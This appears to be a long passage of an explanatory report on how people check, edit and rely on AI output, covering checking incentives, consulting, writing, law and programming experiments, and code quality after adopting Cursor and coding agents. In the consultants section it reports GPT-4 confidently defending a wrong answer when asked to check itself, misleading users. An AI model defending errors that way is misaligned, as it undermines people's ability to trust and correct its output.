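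The model also includes skill, which workers gain faster when they put in more effort and otherwise gradually lose. AI never lowers output at any given level of skill, but it reduces effort, which leaves more workers at the lower levels. Suppose skilled workers produce work with a quality of 90 and unskilled workers produce work with a quality of 70, and AI raises these to 92 and 74. If the share of skilled workers falls from 80% to 40%, average quality drops from 86 to about 81.

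The effect is most likely for new or advanced skills that fade quickly without practice. Aouad and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later test of the library and were not significantly more productive. When workers in the model also differ in how well they handle unreliable AI output, they can split into a group that keeps putting in effort and stays skilled and another that puts in little effort and falls behind.

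### Paying people to check

When an employee bears only part of the loss from a mistake, her employer can give her more reason to check her work by offering a bonus for accuracy. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. They reason that when AI makes fewer mistakes, a careful review is less likely to find one, so the bonus has to be larger to make the review worth the employee's effort.

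The checking rule gives a rough idea of how large a bonus would make checking worthwhile. Suppose the company pays the analyst a bonus for each report that turns out to be right, and she has no other reason to care about mistakes. At an error rate of 20%, checking raises her chance of earning the bonus by 16 percentage points, so a check that costs her $5 is worth doing if the bonus is at least about $31. The bonus has to be about $63 at an error rate of 10%, and $125 at 5%.

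The company also has to pay the bonus on almost every report, because most would have been right without a check. At an error rate of 10%, it would spend about $61 per report to get a check that saves $8. It could recover some of this by cutting the analyst's fixed salary, but the salary can't go below zero.

A company facing such costs may reasonably decide not to pay for oversight. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists several alternatives that Bastani and Cachon consider. The company might delay adopting a better AI, adopt it and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

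The price is high because the company pays for accuracy instead of checking. If the company could see which mistakes the analyst had found, it could pay her $63 for each one. At an error rate of 10%, she would find a mistake in 8% of reports, so the company would spend an average of only $5 per report, which is what the check costs her. But she would then have an incentive to report trivial mistakes or invent them.

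Cachon recommends making inspection quicker and easier. If software that highlights the source of each figure cut the cost of a check from $5 to $2, checking would be worthwhile overall at error rates as low as 2.5%, instead of 6.25%. He also values workers who can judge which tasks to leave to AI, though their judgement is useful only if the AI's failures are predictable.

Suppose a fifth of the analyst's reports cover new products, and the AI gets 21% of those wrong but only 1% of the others. Its average error rate is 5%, too low to justify checking everything. But if she checks only the reports on new products, fewer than 2% of all reports go out with errors, and the total cost per report falls from $5 to about $2.60. She would check those reports even if she bore only half the loss from errors.

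### How consultants divided the work

Some of the most detailed evidence on what people do with an AI's output comes from a study of 244 junior staff at Boston Consulting Group, described in Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*. Researchers gave the consultants interview notes and business data about a fictional company and asked them to write a memo to its chief executive recommending which of its three brands deserved investment. The researchers scored each memo on whether it recommended the right brand and how persuasive it was. The consultants could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, as they liked, and the researchers recorded nearly 5,000 of their exchanges with it.

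The researchers sorted the consultants into three groups. Sixty percent were "cyborgs", who worked with the AI throughout, breaking the problem into parts, questioning its answers and asking it to try again. Another 14% were "centaurs", who did the analysis themselves and used the AI for specific jobs. One asked it how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. The other 27% were "self-automators", who typically pasted all the material into one or two prompts and accepted the result. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, 44% of the self-automators, or about one in eight of all the consultants, changed nothing in the AI's output, and the rest of the self-automators made only superficial edits.

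Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. The memos by cyborgs and centaurs were about equally persuasive, and the self-automators' memos were less so. Questioning the AI did not always protect the cyborgs from its mistakes. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) reports that when some of them asked the AI to check its own work, it defended a wrong answer so confidently that they accepted it. In terms of the checking rule, these consultants spent effort on a check that caught few errors.

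| Working style | Share of consultants | Accuracy of the recommendation | Persuasiveness of the memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Lower than centaurs | About the same as centaurs |
| Centaur | 14% | Highest | About the same as cyborgs |
| Self-automator | 27% | Lower than centaurs | Lowest |

Candelon and colleagues advise companies to encourage the centaur style when accuracy matters most. The experiment cannot show that this would work, because the consultants chose their own styles. Someone who already knows how to compare three brands has less need to hand the analysis to an AI and is also more likely to get the answer right. If that explains the centaurs' accuracy, a self-automator told to work like a centaur might take longer and still get the answer wrong. To measure the effect of the style, researchers would have to assign styles at random.

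The shares are better evidence than the comparison of results because they come from logs of what the consultants did, but they may not apply to ordinary office work. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the consultants were diligent, motivated and aware that researchers were watching, and that people in many organisations copy and paste much more. However, a consultant who sent a single prompt may have read the answer carefully before accepting it. Candelon and colleagues warn that figures on editing can mislead in a similar way, because a cyborg who accepts the tenth version of a memo looks the same as a self-automator who accepts the first.

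### What workers say about checking

Logs record what people typed but not why they stopped. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week to describe recent examples of using it. The researchers illustrated critical thinking with examples such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of some code. Participants said they had thought critically in 59% of the 936 cases they described.

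Workers were less likely to report critical thinking on tasks they trusted the AI to do well. The odds halved with each additional point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale. They were about 30% higher for each point of confidence workers had in their own ability, and about 36% higher for each point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's answer.

Their reasons for not thinking critically correspond closely to the terms of the checking rule:

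- **Low error rate:** 83 participants mentioned trusting or relying on the AI.
- **Small loss:** 55 considered the task trivial, such as writing a social media post.
- **High cost of checking:** 44 lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota said he risked losing his job if he missed it.
- **Small share of errors caught:** 58 had trouble inspecting the answer, for example because they didn't know the subject.
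- **Loss falls on others:** 11 did not see checking as their job. One marketing writer left it to another part of the team.

These answers do not show whether people checked too little. Participants may have trusted the AI most on tasks it did well, which needed little checking. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the AI's answers were right, so they cannot distinguish justified trust from complacency. Confidence in the AI may lead people to check less, but checking less may also keep their confidence high, because they have fewer chances to find errors.

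Participants also reported that AI reduced the effort of recalling information in 72% of examples and of organising ideas in 79%, but that it reduced the effort of evaluating the quality of the work in only 55%. They said evaluation took more effort with AI in 16% of examples, compared with about 4% for recall. Lee and colleagues conclude that AI moves effort from gathering information to verifying it, and from doing a task to overseeing it.

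These survey findings depend on what participants remembered and were willing to say. "Less effort" could also mean that a participant thought just as hard but found it easier with help, or left the thinking to the AI, an ambiguity the researchers recognise. The timings from the experiments with recruiters and illustrators are therefore stronger evidence about effort, but they cover only two tasks, while the survey covers hundreds.

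### Believing that AI did the creative part

People may also hold back because they no longer feel their contribution matters, a reason the checking rule leaves out. The experiment that Brookings summarised tested this without giving anyone an AI tool. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. They told a random half that a marketing professional had written the slogans and the other half that AI marketing software had. After rating the slogans, participants could offer one of their own.

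About 26% did so. The AI label reduced the share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%. It also lowered ratings of how meaningful the task was, by a very small 0.07 standard deviations. The fall in effort came mainly from the Dutch participants, although the Brookings article describes the effects as similar in both countries.

Writing a slogan takes effort, so this result does not depend on people's own reports of how hard they tried. But the slogan was an unpaid extra at the end of a survey, and the researchers recorded only whether people wrote one, not how long they spent on it or how good it was. An employee who has to hand in a finished campaign cannot skip the work as easily as a survey participant can.

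An earlier experiment suggested the opposite. According to Nikolova and colleagues, Abel and Johnson gave 654 Americans the same short story, labelled as written by either ChatGPT or a human. Some participants said how much typing they would do to read the ending, then did a one-minute typing task. Those who thought ChatGPT had written the story typed about 19% more words. Copying text in exchange for an ending is very different from volunteering an idea, so both results may be right. Neither experiment measured how carefully employees correct an AI draft, which is a different task again.

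## Writing and analysis in controlled experiments

People who barely edit or check an AI draft may still hand in better work than before if the draft is better than what they would have written themselves. To test whether it is, researchers have given professionals realistic tasks with and without AI and asked experts to grade the results.

### ChatGPT and professional writing

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran one of the first such experiments, within three months of ChatGPT's release. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each did two 20- to 30-minute writing tasks from their own occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then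 ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated program so both groups had the same interruption.

Each participant received $10 plus up to $14 depending on their grades. Three experienced people from that participant's occupation graded each text blind, from 1 to 7.

On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average, and the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less. The ChatGPT group's grades were 18% higher, or 0.45 standard deviations. Writers with low grades on the first task gained one to two points and saved about ten minutes. Writers with high grades saved as much time, but their grades stayed the same. As a result, grades on the two tasks were much less correlated in the ChatGPT group (0.14) than in the control group (0.41).

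Few participants changed the chatbot's text much. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and 53% said they had edited it. But those who edited worked for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting, and most of their changes were superficial, such as filling in a placeholder. Those who worked longer after pasting did not get higher grades. Graders also scored some raw ChatGPT answers, which did as well as participants' submissions.

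Grades can rise even when writers barely edit ChatGPT's text. Suppose a weak writer usually earns a 3, a strong writer earns a 5, and ChatGPT's text also earns a 5. If both writers submit ChatGPT's text, the average rises from 4 to 5, the gap between them disappears and both save time, but the strong writer's grade stays the same. This is close to what Noy and Zhang found. It also fits the stopping rule, under which a worker adds nothing to a draft that is already better than the one she would have stopped at.

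Some participants could earn an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7, but they saved about as much time as the other participants. This may be weak evidence of how willing they were to work for quality. At the experiment's average rate of pay, $3 is worth about ten minutes of work, so careful editing would have paid off only if it made a high grade much more likely.

Noy and Zhang acknowledge that their tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well. The tasks called for clear, persuasive and fairly generic writing and did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, so the grades mostly measured qualities that a quick reading would reveal. Quality improved less when law students used GPT-4, a stronger model, for legal analysis. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz graded the students' work blind and found large gains in speed but only slight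 and inconsistent gains in quality.

### The consultants' experiment

Dell'Acqua, who ran the recruiters' experiment, also led a much larger one at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. The experiment, published in *Organization Science* as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026), randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. The results counted in the firm's appraisals. The worst 5% lost a recognition that affected their annual bonus, and supervisors heard about the best 20%.

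About half of the consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market by answering 18 questions, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this well. The other half wrote the memo recommending one of three brands. The previous section described the working styles of the 244 consultants in this half who had GPT-4. The researchers designed the memo task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them without guidance.

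| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New shoe** | | | |
| Average grade (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Share of questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case** | | | |
| Right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Minutes worked | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the shoe task, AI improved results on every measure. Business students first graded the answers blind, and the gains were slightly larger when people trained in footwear design regraded them, also blind. As in Noy and Zhang's experiment, the consultants who had done worst on an earlier task without AI gained the most.

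On the brand case, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand, yet graders found their memos more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendation was wrong. Judging the memos by how well they argued would have favored the group with more wrong answers. The trained consultants spent the least time and made the most mistakes, though the difference in accuracy between them and the untrained GPT-4 users could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

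The 19-point difference does not measure how often AI harms consultants' work, because the researchers chose a single case on which they expected AI to fail. The shoe task reveals little about whether people stop early, because consultants had to stay until the time was up. In the brand case they could leave when they finished, and those with AI left 7 to 12 minutes sooner than those without it.

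The boundary between tasks AI can and cannot do has moved since 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that a new model may be able to do any given task that earlier ones could not. By late 2026 AI systems could carry out much longer projects, so they may well be able to handle a case that combines one spreadsheet with some interview notes. The experiment is still useful evidence of how skilled, motivated people respond when an AI gives them a plausible wrong answer, whatever the task.

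More recent studies also find mixed effects. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 128 employees of a multinational industrial company. AI made them faster at all three tasks. It improved quality when they created new material or put existing knowledge into a usable form, but lowered it when they had to acquire knowledge. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports observations of 20 professionals using an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the invalid solutions may be due to less skilled people delegating more.

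### Better models, the same grades

If people mostly hand in what the AI writes, their work should improve as the models do. Merali (2025) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each worked either without AI or with one of 13 language models of different sizes and ages, on tasks such as analysing a statistical test, evaluating vendor contracts or correcting a junior analyst's error-filled report on Greece. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Professionals with over five years of experience in the field graded the work. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable submission and another $15 if it scored at least 5 out of 7.

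Access to any of the models raised the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. To study the effect of better models, Merali focused on tasks that involved only analysis and writing, and also had the graders score answers the models produced alone. On these tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5. People with AI averaged about 4.3 whether they had a weak model or a strong one, even though the models' own answers improved by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. On their own, the weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 and the strongest about 5 to 6.

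The flat trend is unlikely to be due to chance. Merali's standard errors imply that a tenfold increase in compute changed the grades of people using AI by between −0.33 and +0.27 points, well below the models' own improvement of 0.51 points.

Low effort explains only part of this. Someone who stops when her work seems good enough would edit a weak model's answer heavily and a better one less, so her grade would stay the same as long as the model's answer was below her own standard. But if a strong model gave her an answer worth 5 or 6 and she handed it in unchanged, she would get that grade and earn the bonus. If everyone had pasted in the model's answer, grades would have risen by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute. If half had done so and the others' work did not depend on the model, grades would have risen by about 0.26 points, just inside the range that the data allow. So at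 most about half of the participants can have handed in model answers like those that Merali graded.

People can also save effort by hardly using the model or by giving it a vague request. A strong model's answer to a vague request may be much worse than its answer to the full task, in which case the participants never had work that would score a 6 to hand in.

Merali's explanation is that people improved weak answers but made strong ones worse, bringing them closer to their own level. This would fit the behaviour of the recruiters, who often overrode their AI when it was right. But Merali infers it from group averages. To show that editing made strong answers worse, Merali would have to compare each submission with the model's answer that the participant saw. The website used in the experiment monitored participants' use of the models, so its records might make this comparison possible.

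A limit in the grading is a less likely cause. Graders gave the best models' own answers 5 or 6 on the same scale, so they could recognise work better than 4.3. Other experts have also rated unaided AI highly. The Law Reporters' *Stanford Study Finds AI Outperforms Law Professors* (2026) describes a blind comparison in which professors from 14 American law schools preferred AI answers to their colleagues' in 75% of cases. However, if graders reward polish, an edit that corrects the substance but disrupts the prose may lower the grade without making the work worse.

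Merali's results on speed are weaker than they look. People with AI earned 81% more base pay per minute, but their average time fell by only about two minutes out of 27, which could be chance. A few very fast workers can raise average pay per minute a lot while barely changing the average time. For example, two workers who each take 26 minutes to earn $15 make $0.58 a minute. If one takes 3 minutes and the other 49, their average time is the same, but their average pay is $2.65 a minute. Merali also reports that each year of progress in AI cut working time by 8%. That estimate treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so it mixes the benefit of having AI with the benefit of having a better one. Among AI users alone, a tenfold increase in compute cut time by about 6%, which could also be chance (p = 0.31).

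### What the writer learns

A good essay or memo normally shows that its writer understands the subject. A writer who uses AI may produce good work without that understanding, so some researchers also test people after taking the tool away.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of them did. All the students then took a test without help. A week later they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without help. Graders with postgraduate degrees scored the essays blind, and the researchers averaged their scores with those of an AI grader.

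Students with access to AI wrote essays that were 0.34 standard deviations better than the control group's. They also learned more, with test scores 0.28 standard deviations higher on the same day and 0.21 higher a week later. The essays they wrote without AI a week later were 0.24 better. The two one-week differences are less certain (p = 0.07 and 0.08). Some of the same-day test gain may come from cheating, because students who had been allowed AI broke the test rules more often. Excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15.

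Students used AI in very different ways, which the averages don't show. The table compares each group of AI users with the control group, in standard deviations.

| Use of AI | Share of AI users | First essay, with AI | Essay a week later | First test | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly help, such as explanations | 61% | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.34 | +0.24 |
| Help and writing | 27% | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.58 | +0.28 |
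| Mainly writing for them | 9% | +1.50 | −0.14 | +0.29 | −0.24 |

Students who had AI write for them submitted by far the best essays, but a week later they had no advantage. Those who used AI mainly for explanations submitted essays hardly better than the control group's but seem to have kept more of what they learned. The contrast is striking, but only about six students mainly had AI write for them, and all the students chose how to use it. The 35-minute limit also matters because nearly everyone used most of it, so students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes warn that students who can stop when they like may use AI to study less.

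In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave ChatGPT and training to consultants for data-science tasks outside their skills. These consultants did better than a control group on the tasks, but no better on technical questions afterwards. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) found that 673 German IT apprentices did much better with AI, including on tasks beyond their training, and understood the tasks no less well immediately afterwards.

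Experience may affect how much people learn from working with AI. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, describes a trial that the economist David Autor and six Google researchers ran with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. Independent lawyers graded the drafts blind. Access to an AI drafting assistant improved the drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The researchers then had everyone review a patent without AI. According to PyTorchKR's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), senior lawyers who had worked with the assistant did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who had not, while lawyers with less than seven years' experience did no better on average. Only 24 junior lawyers did this review, seven of them from the control group, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate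 gain or loss. Google paid for the trial and supplied the tool.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a trial in which about 100 University of Minnesota law students summarised the law from a packet of sources. Half used AI, and they wrote better summaries in less time. Both groups then applied the law to a client's problem without AI. The students who had used AI earlier did better on this task too, perhaps because they had better summaries to work from.

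In the last step, everyone used AI to revise the client memo. Weak memos tended to improve, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Minnesota Law attributes the decline to AI taking the place of careful thinking. But a memo may get a high grade partly by luck, and it would then tend to score lower if graded again unchanged. Because no group revised without AI, we can't tell how much of the decline would have happened anyway. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* adds that students had only 20 minutes for this revision, so haste may also have contributed.

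### Repeated work, real consequences and changing standards

Most of these experiments asked for a few short pieces of work from people who may have been new to the tool. Two thirds of Noy and Zhang's ChatGPT group had never used it before. After writing a hundred reports with it, people might know its typical mistakes, or they might have stopped reading its drafts. The patent trial is somewhat reassuring, because the gain in drafting was about as large after three months as at the start. But only 91 of the 133 lawyers completed every part, and they knew that others would grade their drafts, which were test assignments. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), also includes a plan to have Google's patent lawyers grade drafts from the participants' everyday work, which would be closer to how people use AI outside an experiment.

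Bad work also had mild consequences. Participants risked a few dollars or, at Boston Consulting Group, part of a bonus, but no company invested in the wrong brand and no client lost a case because of their work. An employee who could lose a client over a mistake may check more carefully, but she may also have less time, and nobody has asked her to concentrate on one report. Noy and Zhang add that office workers depend more on promotions than on payments for each text, so they may want to be seen working hard or to develop their own style. In a reply on Leiter Reports (2026), the Minnesota researchers acknowledge that AI may have helped their students partly because the students were given all the sources and told how to use AI, which a law partner seldom does for an associate.

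Finally, an experiment compares people with and without AI while readers still expect the same of both. Once everyone has AI, managers may raise their standards, and quality would rise further than the experiment predicts. But journalists who receive fifty equally polished press releases a day may stop reading them, and a good release may then be worth less to the company than a mediocre one used to be. Noy and Zhang suggest that readers may value a message less once it no longer shows that a person put thought into it. To measure such changes, researchers would have to give AI to some whole firms or markets and not to others, and track what work managers accept and how readers respond to it.

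## Programming: whether the code gets worse

Software projects record every change, and many of these records are public, so researchers can follow everyday work for months after people start using AI. Few writing experiments did this. Code also has to be easy to change later, and a quick reading doesn't show whether it is. A program may do everything its first users want and still be so tangled that the next feature takes a week instead of a day. Programmers call such code hard to maintain, and they call the extra work it will cause "technical debt".

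### Pull requests and measures of quality

Most teams keep a project's files and their history in a repository, often on the website GitHub. A developer saves each set of edits as a commit. When she wants the team to adopt her edits, she opens a pull request, which shows the proposed changes line by line. Automatic tests usually run on the changes, colleagues comment or ask for corrections, and someone with permission either merges the changes into the project or rejects them. A coding agent can do the developer's part, from reading the task to opening the pull request.

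A merged pull request was acceptable to the person who merged it. Some companies also count pull requests as output, and one ordered its developers to double theirs with AI. Merges and pull request counts are weak measures of code quality, so researchers use others.

| Measure | What researchers count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Defects | Bugs that developers later trace to a change | Bugs that nobody has found yet |
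| Reversals | Merged changes that developers later undo | Bad changes that developers patch or put up with |
| Static-analysis warnings | Suspicious patterns that a checking program finds without running the code | Errors of logic, and whether a pattern does any harm |
| Cognitive complexity | Branches and loops, with extra points when one sits inside another | Misleading names and poor overall design |
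| Duplication | The share of lines in long repeated blocks | Short repetitions, and the same idea written in two ways |
| Later rewriting, or churn | Further changes to the same code | Whether developers are fixing faults or adding features |
| Time for another developer to change the code | Minutes spent on a set task | Trouble that appears only after many changes |

Suppose an online shop charges for delivery by country and weight in kilograms. A developer asks an AI assistant for a function that works out the price, and gets this:

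```python
def delivery_price(weight, country):
    if country == "US":
        if weight <= 1:
            return 5
        elif weight <= 5:
            return 9
        else:
            return 20
    elif country == "CA":
        if weight <= 1:
            return 8
        elif weight <= 5:
            return 14
        else:
            return 30
```

The prices are right and every test passes, but both weight limits appear twice. When the shop raises the middle limit from 5 to 6 kilograms, a developer may change only the American branch. A parcel of 5.5 kilograms to Canada would then still cost $30 instead of $14. Tests that use parcels of 1, 3 and 10 kilograms would not catch the mistake. A shorter version avoids the problem:

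```python
PRICES = {"US": (5, 9, 20), "CA": (8, 14, 30)}

def delivery_price(weight, country):
    small, medium, large = PRICES[country]
    if weight <= 1:
        return small
    if weight <= 5:
        return medium
    return large
```

Each limit now appears once. Under the usual scoring rules, the first version scores 10 for cognitive complexity and the second scores 2. Every further country adds 5 points to the first and none to the second. If the developer's manager only checks that the tests pass, the first version is already acceptable. Tidying it would take her a few minutes, and the benefit would probably go to someone else.

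### Projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI that can edit several files, run commands and correct its own errors. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for the configuration files that Cursor users often add to a repository. They found 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and matched them with 1,380 that had not but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity. They then estimated the effect of adoption with difference-in-differences.

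In the first month, projects with Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. That gain disappeared after two months, but the decline in quality lasted longer. Over the whole period after adoption, static-analysis warnings were about 30% higher and cognitive complexity about 41% higher than the researchers expected without Cursor. Duplication did not clearly change, but SonarQube, the program they used to check the code, usually counts only repeated blocks of at least 10 statements or 100 words and symbols, so it would miss the repetition in the delivery function.

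Complicated code may explain some of the lost speed. He et al. found that projects added fewer lines after their code complexity or warnings rose. But they estimate that complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the whole gain from Cursor, far more than it did. They suspect that many developers tried the tool enthusiastically, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain in lines persisted in months when developers were still adjusting Cursor's configuration files.

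A configuration file shows that somebody set up Cursor, but not how much the team used it, so light use may have diluted the results. Consistent with this, warnings and complexity rose more in projects with heavy use, where the people who had edited Cursor's files also made at least 80% of the commits. Many projects in the comparison group probably used other AI tools, such as ChatGPT or the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. The study therefore measures the effect of adding Cursor to the usual practice of the time, which already included some AI.

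The results for quality also depend on the statistical method. He and colleagues tried three versions of difference-in-differences:

| Method | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | +30% | +42% |
| Older standard method, which can mislead when projects adopt at different times | +18% | +26% |
| Separate estimate for each month's adopters, then averaged | −10% (could be chance) | −4% (could be chance) |

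He and colleagues suggest that the third method showed no rise partly because few projects adopted in any one month, which makes its estimates noisy. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the standard errors imply that this method's results are compatible with rises of at most about 14% in warnings and 20% in complexity, well below the main estimates. The third method also adjusts only for what projects were like before adoption, while the other two also adjust for later changes, such as growth. All three methods show that projects added more lines, but He and colleagues advise caution about the results on quality.

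### Projects that adopted coding agents

Cursor's users mostly worked alongside the AI in an editor. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) applied the same main method to tools that open pull requests themselves, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. They dated adoption from a project's first agent pull request, usually in the spring or early summer of 2025, and included only projects with at least ten such pull requests. They separated projects that had already used an AI editor from those with no sign of one.

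| | Agents were the first visible AI tool | An AI editor came first |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with agents | 401 | 117 |
| Commits | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%* |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19%* |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% | +43% |
| Duplication | +8%* | −1%* |
| Share of comment lines | +4%* | +22% |

\* Could easily be chance.

The paper's headline figures, increases of about 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity, are roughly midway between those for the two groups. Agents sped up work only in projects where they were the first AI tool, but complexity rose in both groups. In projects that already had AI editors, comments made up more of the code, which may help the next reader a little.

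The results for this second group are weak. The researchers had only 73 comparison projects for it, and the group's code was already unusually complex two months before an agent's first pull request, so the agents could not have caused that early difference. Perhaps these projects had begun a period of rapid development, which raised complexity and led them to try an agent. Agarwal and colleagues also found a few such early differences in warnings and call them concerning, though they see no sustained trend. The study relies on the main method from the Cursor study, so its similar results do not settle the doubt that the third method raised.

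### More code or worse code

Suppose a project has 10,000 lines of code and 100 warnings. If it grows to 13,000 lines and the new code is as good as the old, it will have 130 warnings, a rise of 30%. Both studies measured warnings and complexity for whole projects, so growth in project size could account for much of what they found.

The researchers tried to rule out project size as the explanation. They estimated how warnings and complexity vary with the number of lines in projects without the tool, then used this relationship to predict what each adopting project would have had at its actual size. After this adjustment, warnings rose 30% and complexity 41% with Cursor, and 18% and 39% with agents.

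He and colleagues also ran a stricter analysis that controlled for each project's level in the previous month and the number of lines it had just added. In this analysis, Cursor itself had no effect on warnings (−1%), and the size of the codebase explained most of the change. Complexity was still 9% higher with Cursor. They conclude that the extra warnings came largely from producing more code, and that code written with Cursor was also more complex in itself.

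The stricter analysis holds the previous month's complexity fixed, so the 9% measures only what Cursor adds immediately and is not simply a corrected version of the 41%. These additions can build up. If half of any excess carried over to the next month, for example, the total would eventually reach about 19%. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for size only in the first way, so there is no equivalent estimate for agents. In projects that already had AI editors, complexity rose even though agents did not increase the lines added. That would suggest worse code, but complexity was already high before the agents were introduced.

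Adjusting for code size can also hide a real loss. Suppose an AI system writes 200 lines for a feature that a person would have written in 100, with the same number of warnings per line. After adjustment the code looks as good, but the next developer has twice as much to read and twice as many warnings to deal with. Researchers would need to compare code that does the same job to detect this. Neither study counted features, and commits are a poor substitute because AI can increase the number of commits much more than the number of releases of finished software.

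### Giving the code to another developer

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) compared code written with and without AI for the same task. Their experiment ran in late 2024 and early 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants extended the search in a small Java web application for finding recipes. They produced 39 working solutions with AI and 37 without. The most common AI tools were GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and nobody left the whole task to an autonomous agent.

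In the second phase, new developers received one of these solutions at random and had to make recipes searchable by cost as well. None of these developers used AI. The researchers timed the work and rated the resulting code with CodeHealth, a 1-to-10 score from the company CodeScene, where Borg works. The score is lower when code contains patterns that make it harder to understand.

| | Extending code written with AI | Extending code written without AI | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
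|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who finished | 40 | 35 | |
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of code that tests run | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average self-rated productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of the differences is clear, and the two that bear most directly on maintenance slightly favour AI. The experiment could still have missed moderate harm to maintainability. Borg and colleagues planned for at least 128 developers in the second phase but got 75. Their 95% interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, which would be a delay of more than a fifth. The times are also rough, because about half of all participants took breaks or worked in several sittings, and many of those estimated their own hours.

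The code differed more in its details than in its overall score. Of the developers who received AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of those who received code written without AI. One common cause was adding another condition to a search function that already had several. Developers who received code written without AI more often passed long lists of separate numbers and pieces of text between functions, which also makes code harder to follow. Such differences may have largely cancelled out in the CodeHealth score.

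The median AI user added 123 lines in the first phase, compared with 166 for people without AI. But four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, one of them 10,788, while nobody without AI added more than 660. So a few people can produce most of the growth in code while the typical person writes no more than before. The two largest contributions also had the highest CodeHealth scores, which suggests that a very long contribution can still be tidy.

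Borg and colleagues randomised who received which code, but not who used AI to write it. They gave AI to people who preferred working with it, and this group included more Java beginners. They adjusted for Java skill in part of their analysis and still found no clear effect on time. They did find a small improvement of about 0.1 points in CodeHealth when the first developer was a habitual AI user.

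They also left the acceptance standard vague on purpose. Solutions had to pass a set of tests, but in 21 comments participants said they were unsure how much more to do. Some did the bare minimum, while others spent hours improving the code. The participants were volunteers whose main reward was a signed book, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much developers tidy AI code under a deadline.

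The experiment does not contradict the Cursor study. The experiment tested one change to an application of about 2,500 lines, while Cursor's effect on complexity accumulated over months. If code is 9% more complex, the next developer may lose only a few minutes, too few for an experiment of this size to detect.

### Differences between agents

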